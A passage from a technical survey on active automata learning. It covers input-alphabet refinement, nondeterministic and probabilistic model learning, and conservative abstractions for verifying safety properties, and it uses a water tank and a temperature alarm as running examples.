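More detailed outputs can still help a model in which one input can have several outputs, but the input and output together determine the next state. CASTLE's decision processes work this way. *Learning Abstracted Non-deterministic Finite State Machines* (Pferscher and Aichernig, 2020) also learned models of this kind, called observable nondeterministic machines, from five message brokers, which are programs that pass messages between devices.

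In the tank, the outputs *low* and *medium* can then lead to different states. Another pour might fill the tank after *medium* but cannot after *low*, because *low* means the level is below 0.5 and a pour adds at most 0.5. A deterministic Mealy machine cannot make this distinction, because the input word alone determines its state.

Other methods observe the network's internal state directly. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici analysed a network that predicts the next word of a sentence and has 1,000 units in its recurrent layer. Their algorithm, CrySSMEx, groups the network's state vectors and counts how often one group follows another. In an early version of the extracted machine, the word "that" led to a singular-verb state or a plural-verb state with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The network always predicted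 a verb of the correct number, but the machine appeared random because one of its states contained both singular and plural nouns. CrySSMEx splits such ambiguous states until every probability is 0 or 1.

A learner that works from input words would not have this conflict, since "boy that" and "boys that" are different words. But the conflict in the tank would remain even if the learner knew the exact internal state. At a level of exactly 0.7, a pour of 0.3 fills the tank and a pour of 0.2 does not, so the next output still depends on which amount *pour* stands for.

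## Refining the input alphabet when observations conflict

The tank's conflict disappears only if amounts that behave differently have different symbols, so *pour* must be split. MELA splits symbols by deepening its decision trees, but it chooses the new cuts from recorded data. An active learner can run new queries to find out exactly which values behave differently, as *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* describes.

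### Representatives, witnesses and splits

The method starts with a coarse input alphabet, which may have only one symbol, and one representative for each symbol. The output symbols stay fixed. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Learn.** The learner runs L* or a similar algorithm and uses only the representatives in its queries. Each symbol then has one fixed value, so a deterministic system produces no conflicts at this stage.
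2. **Test.** A tester compares the hypothesis with the system on sequences of arbitrary concrete inputs until it finds a counterexample.
3. **Check the cause.** The mapper replaces every input in the counterexample with the representative of its symbol and runs the new sequence. If the final output stays the same, the hypothesis is wrong even for the representatives, and the learner adds a state as usual. If the final output changes, the alphabet is too coarse.
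4. **Find the witness.** If the alphabet is too coarse, the mapper returns to the original counterexample and replaces one input at a time, from left to right, until the final output changes. Suppose this happens when it replaces the input c with the representative c′. The inputs before c, which are already representatives, form the prefix p. The inputs after c, which are still the original ones, form the suffix d. The sequences p, c, d and p, c′, d have different final outputs, so they are a witness that c and c′ need different symbols.
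5. **Split.** The old symbol keeps c′ as its representative, and c becomes the representative of a new symbol.
6. **Continue.** The learner adds c to its inputs and resumes with the table it already has.

To classify any other value v of the old symbol, the mapper runs p, v, d. If the final output is the same as with c, v gets the new symbol. Otherwise, v keeps the old one.

The mapper therefore stores tests instead of formulas. This works for inputs of any kind, but finding a value's symbol can take several queries if that symbol has split several times. The finished automaton also doesn't show where a symbol begins and ends. If the inputs are numbers and a symbol covers a single range, bisection can find the boundary. Ten queries are enough to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001.

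### A protocol with a counter

The 2011 paper's example is a small program that receives numbered messages. It has two kinds of input: *msg* delivers a message with a number and some data, and *recv* prompts the program to return the data and send an acknowledgement. The program accepts a message only if its buffer is empty and the message number has the right parity, which is even for the first message, odd for the second, and so on. Because the program counts every message it accepts, it has infinitely many states.

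The learner starts with two symbols, *msg* and *recv*, and uses message 0 to represent *msg*. After the program accepts and delivers message 0, it expects an odd-numbered message, so it ignores further copies of message 0. The first hypothesis therefore has three states and predicts that the program will produce no more output after one delivery.

A counterexample with messages 72 and 73 contradicts this:

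| Sequence | Outputs |
|---|---|
| message 72, *recv*, message 73 | new data, acknowledgement 0, new data |
| message 0, *recv*, message 73 | new data, acknowledgement 0, new data |
| message 0, *recv*, message 0 | new data, acknowledgement 0, nothing |

Replacing message 72 with message 0 changes nothing, and *recv* is its own representative, but replacing message 73 with message 0 changes the final output. The witness therefore consists of the prefix "message 0, *recv*", the two messages 73 and 0, and an empty suffix. The symbol *msg* splits into *msg0*, still represented by message 0, and *msg1*, represented by message 73.

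To classify message 58, the mapper runs the sequence message 0, *recv*, message 58. The program doesn't respond to the last message, so message 58 belongs to *msg0*. In this way, the mapper sorts all messages into even and odd without any prior information about parity. The learner then produces a correct four-state automaton, although the program has infinitely many inputs and states.

Howar and colleagues also applied a prototype to the biometric passport. Aarts and colleagues had needed several rounds of manual work to find a suitable alphabet for it. The prototype started from a far too coarse alphabet and reached the same result automatically.

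### Why the alphabet is as coarse as possible

The optimality theorem assumes that the system is deterministic and that a perfect oracle answers the equivalence queries. If the algorithm terminates, then:

- the final alphabet is the coarsest refinement of the starting alphabet under which the system is behaviour-deterministic;
- the learned automaton correctly predicts the system's output for every sequence of symbols from this alphabet.

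The algorithm splits a symbol only if two values it covers produce different final outputs when placed between the same prefix and suffix. If those values shared a symbol, the same sequence of symbols could produce two different outputs, so every alphabet that avoids conflicts must separate them. The algorithm therefore never makes an unnecessary split. It also never merges symbols, so any needless distinction in the starting alphabet remains, which is a reason to start with a coarse one.

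Each counterexample adds at least one state or one symbol, so an algorithm that ends with n states and k input symbols needs at most n + k equivalence queries. If the longest counterexample has m inputs, the algorithm needs at most kn² + m(n + k) output queries. For the protocol, n = 4, k = 3 and m = 3, so the limits are 7 equivalence queries and 69 output queries. The limit on output queries appears to leave out the queries for looking up symbols.

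The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm terminates, which requires that there be some finite alphabet under which the system is deterministic and behaves like a finite automaton. If testing misses a counterexample, the alphabet may stay too coarse without anyone noticing.

### Tomte: refining a mapper with memory

This method's symbols don't depend on earlier events in a run, so it cannot handle the login system, where the correct password depends on what the user registered. Tomte, a 2012 tool from Aarts and colleagues, instead refines a mapper with memory.

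Tomte's mapper stores the first and last value of every input parameter. For each parameter, an abstraction table lists the stored values the mapper compares it with. The symbol for an input shows which listed value, if any, each parameter equals. The table starts empty, so at first all login attempts have the same symbol.

When values repeat during testing, a conflict may appear, as in the SIP case with the responses 200 and 481. Tomte then searches for the equality that caused it:

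1. It picks a value that repeats an earlier one, where the table does not yet list the comparison, and replaces it with a fresh value. If the final output stays the same, this repetition is irrelevant, so Tomte keeps the fresh value and tries another repetition.
2. If the output changes, Tomte restores the value and replaces the earlier occurrence instead. If the output changes again, Tomte concludes that it matters whether the two values are equal, and adds the comparison to the table. If not, it keeps this replacement and continues the search.
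3. After adding a comparison, it restarts the learner with the larger alphabet.

In the SIP test, replacing a repeated 9 had no effect. The number 16 appeared both in an INVITE message, which starts a call, and in a later PRACK message, which acknowledges a provisional response. Replacing either 16 changed the final response from 200 to 481, so Tomte added a comparison between these two parameters. After two refinements, it produced a correct model with 14 states. This took 1,153 learning queries, 101 test queries and about four seconds, not counting the last round of tests.

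For the login system, a full table corresponds to the generic mapper, which has 164 input symbols. Each name or password equals either one of eight stored values or none of them, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 symbols for each of *Register* and *Login*. Tomte needed only two comparisons to reach its seven symbols. It has more symbols than the handmade mapper because it checks the name and password separately and so distinguishes several kinds of failed login.

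Tomte always terminates on the systems for which Aarts and colleagues designed it. These systems can compare values for equality but not calculate with them, and can remember only the first and last values of a parameter. The table therefore has finitely many possible entries, and no conflicts can remain once it is full.

### Why equality tests do not suit thresholds

The guarantee for a full table relies on a symmetry. If one replaces all the values in a run so that equal values stay equal and different values stay different, the system behaves the same way, apart from any special constants. A login system has this symmetry because it doesn't matter whether the password is 5 or 7, as long as the user enters the same one again.

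The tank doesn't have this property. Even a full table gives the sequences 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, 0.9 the same symbols, because each consists of two different values, but only 0.8, 0.9 fills the tank.

Tomte could also draw a false conclusion. Suppose a test fills the tank by pouring 0.6 twice. Replacing either 0.6 with a fresh value of 0.1 leaves the tank at 0.7. Tomte would infer that it matters whether the two amounts are equal, although pouring 0.6 and then 0.5 also fills the tank.

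In *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets*, Mens and Maler (2015) make a similar criticism of register automata, which store input values and compare them with later ones. These automata make little use of the alphabet's structure beyond equality. For real numbers, the most important part of that structure is their order.

### Refinement never ends on the tank

Splitting symbols at thresholds does use the order of the numbers, but it still cannot remove all conflicts from the tank. Let *pour* stand for any amount from 0 to 1, and take any two amounts u < u′. They leave the tank at different levels, and a next pour of 1 − u′ fills it after u′ but not after u. This is a witness with an empty prefix and the suffix 1 − u′, so the two amounts need different symbols. Since they could be any two amounts, every amount needs its own symbol. A finite alphabet that covers all amounts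 must give two of them the same symbol, so it always leaves a conflict. (The mapper that keeps a running total avoids this because its symbols depend on the level.)

The refinement algorithm finds these conflicts one at a time. Suppose the only symbol is *pour*, with the representative 0.2. The first hypothesis has five states. The first three splits could be:

| Counterexample | After replacing the first pour | Symbol that splits | New symbols | States afterwards |
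|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5: level 1, *full* | 0.2, 0.5: level 0.7, *not full* | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5) and [0.5, 1] | 6 |
| 0.6, 0.4: level 1, *full* | 0.5, 0.4: level 0.9, *not full* | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 0.6) and [0.6, 1] | 6 |
| 0.3, 0.7: level 1, *full* | 0.2, 0.7: level 0.9, *not full* | [0, 0.5) | [0, 0.3) and [0.3, 0.5) | 8 |

A range includes an endpoint marked with a square bracket and excludes one marked with a round bracket. After these splits, the four representatives are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The amounts 0.6 and 0.8 still share a symbol, but the sequence 0.8, 0.2 separates them. Every range that contains two amounts can split again, however many splits follow.

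The same problem arises whenever a system accumulates its inputs, as the leader's speed accumulates its accelerations in the platooning study. If a symbol covered a range of accelerations, some later inputs would usually reveal the differences between them. A neural simulator trained on such a vehicle should behave similarly if it has learned the physics.

### Real-valued inputs with finitely many states

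The problem is that the exact amount of each pour affects every later level until the tank is full, not that the inputs are real numbers. The tank therefore differs from the systems Mens and Maler consider, which have a small, finite memory and in which the exact value of an input affects only the transition it triggers.

An alarm with two thresholds satisfies the condition. Suppose it switches on when a temperature reading reaches 50 and switches off when a reading falls below 40. After each reading, it outputs *on* or *off*. The refinement algorithm could start with one symbol and the representative 0:

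1. The first hypothesis always predicts *off*, but a reading of 60 gives *on*. The witness has an empty prefix and an empty suffix, so the mapper classifies each reading by giving it to a freshly reset alarm. Readings of 50 or more get a new symbol, represented by 60.
2. The new hypothesis predicts *on* and then *off* for the readings 60, 45, because 45 still has the same symbol as 0. The alarm actually stays on. The mapper now classifies the readings below 50 by giving them to the alarm after a reading of 60, so those from 40 up to 50 get their own symbol.

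The learner then finds the correct automaton with two states and three input symbols. Both cuts are exact because the alarm determines them, even though the mapper never computes 40 or 50.

### Stopping early

For a system like the tank, refinement needs a stopping rule. One rule is to refuse any split that would create a range narrower than a minimum width w. The mapper must then represent its symbols as ranges and locate their boundaries. Other rules limit the number of symbols or queries, or stop refinement once random tests rarely contradict the automaton. Limiting the length of the tests doesn't help, because the tank's witnesses are only two pours long.

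Suppose the refinement stops with equal ranges of width w, each represented by its lowest value. If a random test consists of two pours drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it contradicts the automaton with probability w/2:

| Minimum width | Input symbols | States | Cells in L*'s table (at least) | Two-pour tests that contradict the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 1,110 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 101 | 1,010,100 | 0.5% |

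Dividing the width by 10 makes the table about 900 times larger but reduces the error rate only by a factor of 10.

An automaton with a low average error rate can also be wrong most of the time on particular sequences. With a width of 0.1, the automaton represents every pour between 0.3 and 0.4 as 0.3. It puts the level after three such pours at 0.9, so it classifies the sequence as safe. But if the actual amounts are uniformly distributed over the range, the three pours fill the tank in five out of six runs. With a width of 0.01, the automaton makes the same error, equally often, for three pours between 0.33 and 0.34. Finer ranges make such sequences rarer, but the automaton is no more reliable on those that remain.

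Stopping early therefore violates the assumption behind the inclusion theorem. The automaton may still be exact for the representatives, but it no longer covers all the values its symbols stand for.

For a one-sided safety property, a better choice of representatives can restore part of the guarantee. If each range includes its highest value and that value is the representative, the automaton never underestimates the tank's level, so when a correctly learned automaton predicts *not full*, the tank is not full. Like the earlier argument about smaller additions, this relies on monotonicity, which a neural simulator may lack. In a system like Kolen's recurrent network, where small differences grow exponentially, a minimum width may not even keep the error small.

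For the alarm, the same stopping rule does little harm. If the learner has located each threshold to within 0.01 and the readings are evenly distributed between 0 and 100, only about one reading in 10,000 falls into the uncertain gap around a given threshold. After such a reading, the automaton may disagree with the alarm, but only until a reading is clearly above 50 or clearly below 40.

The positions of the cuts can indicate the kind of system. The alarm's cuts gather around 40 and 50, and the number of states stops growing, while the tank's cuts spread over the whole range and new states keep appearing.

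With a neural simulator, the warning signals that Hansen and Wang measured could also help the mapper reject witnesses that reflect only prediction errors.

### A separate alphabet for each state

The alarm needs three input symbols only because the same symbols must work in every state. When the alarm is off, the only thing that matters is whether a reading is at least 50, and when it is on, whether the reading is below 40, so two symbols per state would be enough. *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2013) extends the refinement algorithm to learn a separate alphabet for each state.

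Each state starts with one symbol that covers all inputs, and the mapper stores the tests that define later splits in a decision tree for that state. Counterexamples are harder to analyse, because the mapper needs to know the current state to find the right representative, and the hypothesis may have the state wrong. The algorithm therefore goes through the counterexample from left to right. At each position, it replaces everything before the current input with the sequence that the learner uses to reach the predicted state. Then it makes two checks:

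- It replaces the current input with its representative in that state. If the final output changes, the symbol splits, but only in that state.
- If the output doesn't change, it replaces everything up to and including this representative with the learner's sequence for the predicted next state. If the output changes now, the hypothesis has merged two different states, and the learner separates them.

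If neither check changes the output, the algorithm moves on to the next input. One counterexample can reveal several mistakes, so the algorithm tests it again after each correction.

This method terminates if the system has finitely many states and outputs and a perfect oracle answers the equivalence queries, even if there are infinitely many inputs. With n states and q outputs, no state needs more than nq symbols, because inputs that lead to the same next state and output can share a symbol. If all the states together need t symbols, the algorithm needs at most n + t equivalence queries. These results don't help with the tank, where any two amounts already lead to different levels from the initial state.

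Isberner and colleagues compared three methods on software models and randomly generated machines, none of them neural networks:

| System | States | Concrete inputs | Output queries without refinement | Output queries with one alphabet | Output queries with an alphabet per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country calling codes | 204 | 200 | 320,200 | 10,953 | 2,600 |
| Generated machine with ten binary parameters | 75 | 1,024 | 80,473,959 | 2,795,183 | 80,455 |
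| Biometric passport | 5 | 264 | 348,744 | 2,052 | 2,966 |
| Pots2, a benchmark model | 664 | 32 | 1,504,181 | 1,483,594 | 234,289 |

The generated machine gains the most from separate alphabets. Such machines check different parameters in different states, so a common alphabet has to distinguish all 1,024 combinations, but each state needs at most two symbols. The passport does slightly worse with separate alphabets than with a common one.

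Refinement also required more equivalence queries. For Pots2, the number rose from 39 without refinement to 96 with one alphabet and 2,840 with an alphabet per state. With a black box, each equivalence query is a new search for a counterexample, so using fewer output queries may not make learning faster overall. Even in these experiments, where queries to simulated models were very fast, learning Pots2 took 14 minutes without refinement and 59 minutes with separate alphabets.

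### Intervals on the transitions

Irie, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata*, label each transition with an explicit condition, such as an interval. This makes the automaton easier to read, and nobody needs to query the system to find out which transition an input takes. Their learner works as follows:

1. It learns an ordinary Mealy machine for a small, finite set of input values.
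2. In each state, it groups these values by next state and output, and extends each value to an interval that ends just before the next known value. If 2, 7 and 10 have one effect and 5 has another, the conditions are [0, 5) or [7, ∞) for the former and [5, 7) for the latter.
3. It asks an equivalence query and adds any new values from the counterexample to its set.

Irie and colleagues prove that the learner terminates if the system has finitely many states, finitely many examples are enough to determine the conditions, and all counterexample values come from a fixed finite set. If this set has s values, the learner needs at most n + s equivalence queries for n states.

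The requirement on counterexamples matters when readings are real numbers. Suppose the alarm is off and the learner's only data are that 0 leaves it off and 60 switches it on, so it places the threshold at 60. If readings are integers, counterexamples such as 55, 52, 51 and 50 lead it to the correct threshold of 50. If they are real numbers, the counterexamples could be 55, 52.5, 51.25 and so on, approaching 50 without reaching it. Someone testing a black box cannot rule out such a sequence without knowing the threshold.

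*Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* (Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for automata that accept or reject sequences of rational numbers. The paper notes that earlier methods assume the oracle always returns the smallest possible counterexample, which here would be 50 itself, while its own algorithm accepts any counterexample. The algorithm searches for each threshold in the Stern–Brocot tree, which arranges all positive fractions with the simplest ones near the top. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 would approach a threshold of 1/3 without ever reaching it, but in the tree 1/3 is two steps below the top.

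The number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of bits needed to write down the thresholds. A threshold stored as a 32-bit number between 0.5 and 1 takes about 50 bits to write as a fraction, which is manageable. But some of the queries are equivalence queries, and random testing is unlikely to pick an input in the tiny gap between an almost correct threshold and the true one. The automaton must also have finitely many states, so this method still cannot learn the tank.

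Irie and colleagues tested their learner on automata based on two Simulink demonstrations, a Mars helicopter and an automatic transmission:

| Benchmark | Values needed to determine the conditions | Equivalence queries | Output queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars helicopter | 36 | 36 | 6,516 | 11 seconds |
| Automatic transmission | 68 | 66 | 86,447 | 41 minutes |

The oracle compared every hypothesis with a complete automaton of the target, so these results don't show that the method works on a black box. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that such an oracle is not very realistic. Replacing it with an efficient testing procedure is future work.

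Explicit conditions must also match the shape of the boundary between inputs that the system treats differently. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, and a system without memory outputs *high* if a + b ≥ 1 and *low* otherwise. No finite combination of separate intervals for a and b describes this slanted boundary exactly, so a learner restricted to such conditions would keep adding more intervals. The 2011 algorithm needs only two symbols, because it classifies each pair by running the system. This difference could matter for neural controllers, whose decision boundaries usually depend on several inputs. Symbols defined by tests can fit such boundaries exactly, but the resulting automaton is harder to interpret.

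### Available software

The 2011 algorithm is part of LearnLib, an open-source Java library. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025), in *LearnLib*, describe the implementation as a generic component that works with several of the library's learning algorithms if the inputs have a finite partition. MvnRepository, an index of Java packages, lists version 19.0.0 of the component, from August 2026. Tomte's last release was in 2016, according to Frohme and colleagues. Irie and colleagues have published their own Java implementation.

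## Learning a nondeterministic or probabilistic model instead

Refining the input alphabet never finishes for the tank, because any two amounts eventually need different symbols. One can instead keep the single symbol *pour* and let it have several outcomes, so that the model can include conflicting observations.

### When the output reveals the next state

In an observable nondeterministic machine, the current state, input and output together determine the next state, so the transition function has the form δ: Q × I × O → Q. *Active learning of nondeterministic finite state machines* (2013) describes these machines as the potentially learnable subclass of nondeterministic machines.

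For the tank with *pour* (any amount above 0 and up to 0.5) and the outputs *low* (below 0.5), *medium* (from 0.5 up to 1) and *full*, three states are enough:

| State | Possible outputs after *pour* |
|---|---|
| *low* (also the initial state) | *low*, *medium* |
| *medium* | *medium*, *full* |
| *full* | *full* |

Each output is the name of the next state. This machine allows exactly the output sequences that the tank can produce. It shows that filling the tank takes at least two pours, but it cannot predict whether a particular second pour will fill it.

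### Merging similar outputs

To learn such a machine, an L*-style learner stores a set of outputs in each cell of its table. Each run shows only one output, so the learner repeats its queries and assumes that finitely many repetitions reveal every possible output. This assumption can fail. If an output occurs in one run out of six, ten repetitions miss it about 16% of the time.

Pferscher and Aichernig added a way to merge states. *Automata Learning for Security Testing and Analysis in Networked Environments* (Pferscher, 2023) explains it with a simplified message broker. The broker's only input symbol is *connect*, and the mapper picks which client sends it. A new client receives *ack*. If a client that is already connected tries again, the broker ends its connection, and the output is *closed*. If no other client is connected, the mapper, which counts clients, reports *closed all* instead.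 Without this extra output, *closed* could lead either to an empty broker or to one that still has clients, so the machine would not be observable.

Earlier learners for observable machines would produce a separate state for each number of connected clients. Pferscher and Aichernig's learner avoids this by keeping two tables. It uses the first, which treats *closed* and *closed all* as the same output, to decide which prefixes lead to the same state. The second keeps the original outputs, which label the transitions. The learned model has two states, one for an empty broker and one for a broker with one or more clients.

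The merged machine allows some behaviour that the broker lacks. For example, after two clients connect, the next output can be *closed all*, although one client would still be connected. Pferscher therefore tests whether the machine includes all of the broker's behaviour, not whether the two are equal.

With five clients that could also subscribe to topics and publish messages, the method learned the same three-state machine for all five real brokers. It took 13,975 to 18,375 output queries and between 4 and 11 hours per broker. A deterministic learner, which needed separate symbols for each client, succeeded only with the broker Mosquitto:

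| Model of Mosquitto | States | Output queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic, with merged outputs | 3 | 13,975 | 4.0 hours |
| Deterministic | 243 | 151,900 | 58.3 hours |

The number 243 is 3⁵, as expected if each of the five clients can be disconnected, connected or subscribed. The other four brokers behaved nondeterministically even with separate symbols.

A person still has to decide which outputs to merge, and missed outputs can distort the learned states. Pferscher reports a test on 50 randomly generated 15-state machines in which the learner repeated every query 30 times. The basic algorithm learned only one machine correctly, while a version that reused earlier observations and removed redundant rows learned all 50.

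### Adding probabilities

A nondeterministic machine does not distinguish an outcome that occurs in half of all runs from one that occurs in one run in a million. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, keep this information by learning deterministic labelled Markov decision processes. In these models, δ(q, i) is a probability distribution over the states that can follow state q after input i, and L(q) is the label, or output, of state q. The model must satisfy this condition:

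**If δ(q, i)(q′) > 0 and δ(q, i)(q″) > 0, then q′ = q″ or L(q′) ≠ L(q″).**

Two different successors of the same state and input must carry different labels. The outcome of an input is still random, but the inputs and labels so far always identify the current state. In Tappler and colleagues' example, a faulty coffee machine that has received a coin and a button press produces *coffee* with probability 0.8 and resets with probability 0.2, giving the label *init*. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) states the same condition and also requires a single initial state.

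The choice of labels affects both the states and the probabilities. Consider a tank that is itself random, so that each *pour* adds 0.25 or 0.5 with equal probability. An exact model then looks like this:

| Labels | States | Probability that the next pour fills the tank, for each state that is not full |
|---|---|---|
| The exact level below 1, or *full* | 5 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1 |
| *low*, *medium*, *full* | 6 | 0, 0, 1/2, 3/4, 1 |
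| *not full*, *full* | 5 | 0, 1/4, 5/6, 1 |

With the labels *low*, *medium* and *full*, a pour from level 0.25 leads to 0.5 or 0.75. Both count as *medium*, so they cannot be separate successors. The model needs one state that represents "0.5 or 0.75, equally likely", from which the next pour fills the tank with probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4. It also needs a state for a tank that is certainly at 0.5, which is reached when the first pour gives *medium*, and another for a tank that is certainly at 0.75. Using fewer labels can therefore increase the number of states. All three models give the same probability of a full tank, 1/4 after two pours and 7/8 after three.

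Tappler and colleagues prove that their learner finds the smallest correct model if a teacher supplies exact output distributions. Their practical version estimates the distributions from repeated runs and converges to the correct model as the data grows without limit. With finite data, a learner may merge different states whose estimated probabilities are similar.

### Why frequencies depend on the policy

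When a state of the model covers several real situations, its probabilities depend on how often each situation occurs in the data. For example, a deterministic tank has two actions, *small* (0.25) and *large* (0.5), and its model has one state per label. An agent that always chooses *small* takes the tank through the levels 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In its data, *small* fills a *medium* tank half of the time. An agent that chooses *small*, *large*, *small* takes the tank through 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and in its data *small* always fills a *medium* tank.

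A learner that separates states by their history can tell these cases apart only if the history contains whatever the agent bases its choices on. In the random tank, the level after the outputs *low, medium* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.75. If an agent sees the exact level and adds 0.25 only at 0.75, its data suggests that adding 0.25 after *low, medium* always fills the tank.

CASTLE's initial data comes from an agent that sees real-valued observations, so its first model describes the environment under that agent's policy. Tappler and Muškardin's later sampling rounds correct the frequencies for the policies used in those rounds, but not necessarily for others.

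### Sampled and conservative successors

Leaving out an outcome can be worse than getting its frequency wrong. In the nondeterministic tank, the first pour gives *medium* only if the amount is exactly 0.5, which random sampling practically never produces. A learner that lists only observed outcomes would therefore produce a model in which filling the tank takes at least three pours, although two pours of 0.5 are enough. A conservative model includes *medium*, because a pour of at most 0.5 can bring an empty tank to 0.5.

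Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain how to build such models when the system's equations are available:

1. Divide the state space into a grid. Each cell becomes a state of the model.
2. For each cell, bound the region that the system can reach in one step from anywhere in the cell. The simplest bound is a box with sides parallel to the axes.
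3. Make every cell that overlaps this box a successor.

For nonlinear systems, the box needs a margin based on how quickly the equations can change within the cell. A polytope, a shape with flat sides at any angle, can fit the region more closely but takes longer to compute. If the system is a black box, one can instead start it from random states and record which cells follow.

Peper and colleagues compared these methods on a linear system, on Mountain Car under a trained neural network policy, and on a unicycle that steers around an obstacle. They constructed the models directly rather than learning them through output queries. The last column shows how many of the cells that truly meet the requirement the model checker could verify:

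| System | Successors from | Time to build | Average successors | Most successors | Correct cells verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 10,000 cells | boxes | 0.2 s | 4.64 | 80 | 83.6% |
| Mountain Car, 10,000 cells | polytopes | 2.5 s | 4.37 | 51 | 89.1% |
| Mountain Car, 10,000 cells | sampling | 2.2 s | 3.77 | 10 | 90.0% |
| Unicycle, 216,000 cells | boxes | 9.1 s | 9.62 | 54 | 21.7% |
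| Unicycle, 216,000 cells | polytopes | 161.9 s | 8.72 | 46 | 22.0% |
| Unicycle, 216,000 cells | sampling | 43.4 s | 6.68 | 22 | 27.1% |

Sampling has the highest percentages, but they don't measure how many cells the model checker verifies wrongly. A model that misses a dangerous transition could score just as well.

The sampling method comes with a statistical guarantee. Peper and colleagues kept sampling until they were 99% confident that a new random state had less than a 1% chance of revealing an unseen transition. This took about 1.4 million samples for Mountain Car and 19.3 million for the unicycle. With the same confidence, the model therefore contains every transition that a random state has at least a 1% chance of revealing.

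The model could lack every transition from almost 100 of Mountain Car's 10,000 equal cells and still satisfy this guarantee. A random state falls into any given cell with a probability of 0.01%, so no single transition has a probability as high as 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.01%, the probability of one whole cell, would require about 12 billion samples by the same formula.

Grids are also impractical for large neural simulators. Dividing each of the 1,536 numbers in DreamerV3's state into just two intervals would give 2¹⁵³⁶ cells.

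### Spurious counterexamples

Conservative models can contain paths that the system cannot follow, even if every transition is real. For example, if each pour adds exactly 0.25 and the cells are *low*, *medium* and *full*, a pour can lead from *low* to *medium* (0.4 to 0.65) and from *medium* to *full* (0.8 to 1.05). The model therefore contains the path *low, medium, full*, although two pours never fill a tank that starts below 0.5.

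Tracking the reachable levels along the path detects this. A pour takes the levels in *low* to the range from 0.25 up to 0.75, and those from 0.5 up are in *medium*. Another pour takes these to the range from 0.75 up to 1, none of which is *full*. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and splitting *medium* at 0.75 removes it. This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and here it splits states, not input symbols.

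Refinement can be slow. For Mountain Car with boxes, Peper and colleagues started with 400 cells and ended with about 6,500 after 77 minutes. The share of correct cells that were verified rose from 8% to 43%. A uniform grid with 10,000 cells took a fraction of a second to build and reached 84%. For the unicycle with boxes, refinement lowered the share from 9.4% to 4.5%.

The model can also stay in *low* forever, although every pour raises the level. If the system provably always leaves a cell within a fixed number of steps, the transition from that cell to itself can be deleted. For the unicycle, deleting such transitions raised the verified share from 24% to 63% with sampled successors, but only from 19.2% to 19.6% with boxes. In the tank, the deletion would also remove the real step from 0 to 0.25, so the model could no longer count pours correctly.

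### Checking a learned model for missing behaviour

With access to the implementation, one can also learn a model from traces and then check whether anything is missing. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]*, do this for automata whose transitions carry conditions on the observed variables. They derive two kinds of completeness conditions:

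- Every possible first step of the system must satisfy the condition on some transition out of the initial state.
- If the current values satisfy the condition on a transition into a state, then the values after one more step must satisfy the condition on some transition out of that state.

If all of these conditions hold, the automaton includes every run of the system, as the inclusion theorem assumes. If it missed a run, that run would have a first step that the automaton cannot follow, and that step would violate one of the conditions. For the sampled tank model, the check of the initial state fails and returns a first pour of 0.5, which random sampling missed. The learner adds this trace and builds a new model.

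A software model checker tests each condition over a single step, starting from any values that fit the condition, including values the system may never reach. Jeppu and colleagues therefore check whether a violation is reachable. If the check is inconclusive, they treat the violation as reachable, which may add impossible behaviour to the model but never removes real behaviour.

They tested the method on C code generated from 28 Simulink Stateflow models, none of them neural networks. For an automatic transmission, a model learned from a million random inputs satisfied only 20% of its completeness conditions. Their method reached 100% in six rounds, which took about an hour, nearly all of it spent on checking. Random inputs also gave incomplete models for half of the benchmarks on which the passive learner worked.

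Some checks did not finish within the ten-hour limit. In one benchmark, memory and array operations made even single-step checks slow. Neural simulators would probably have the same problem, because their computations consist largely of array operations.

### Choosing a kind of model

If refinement terminates, the refined model can give more definite answers than a nondeterministic one. With only one input symbol, *reading*, a nondeterministic model of the temperature alarm allows both *on* and *off* after every reading, so it cannot be used to confirm that a reading of 60 switches the alarm on. The refined model can, because it has three input symbols.

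Nondeterminism is more useful when refinement would never end, as with the tank, or when separate symbols would make the alphabet too large, as with the brokers' clients. If the model will support a safety claim, its successors should come from proven bounds or pass a completeness check, because repeated queries alone can miss rare outcomes.

A probabilistic model suits a simulator that is itself random, such as DreamerV3, provided each input symbol has one fixed value. If a symbol covers a range, the probabilities also depend on how the mapper chooses values from that range. With uniform draws between 0 and 0.5, three pours fill the tank with probability 1/6, but an operator who always pours 0.5 fills it on the second pour. It is safer to give each of a few fixed amounts its own input symbol, so that the probabilities describe only the simulator's own random draws.

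## Which safety properties the learned automaton can express

A model checker can only check properties written in the automaton's symbols, so the alphabet limits which properties anyone can prove, even when the automaton is correct.

### A test for expressibility

A concrete trace is a sequence of concrete inputs and outputs, and its abstract trace is the sequence of symbols the mapper assigns to them.

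**A property is expressible exactly when any two concrete traces with the same abstract trace either both satisfy it or both violate it.**

If this condition holds, we can mark each abstract trace as allowed or forbidden by checking any one of its concrete traces, and the mark will be correct for all the others. If it fails, some abstract trace corresponds to both an allowed and a forbidden concrete trace, so either mark is wrong for one of them.

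The property that the tank's level never falls is not expressible, because the level sequence 0.25, 0.5 satisfies it and 0.5, 0.25 violates it, but both become *not full, not full*. The tank cannot produce the falling sequence, but the test still has to include it because nobody knows in advance which traces a black box can produce.

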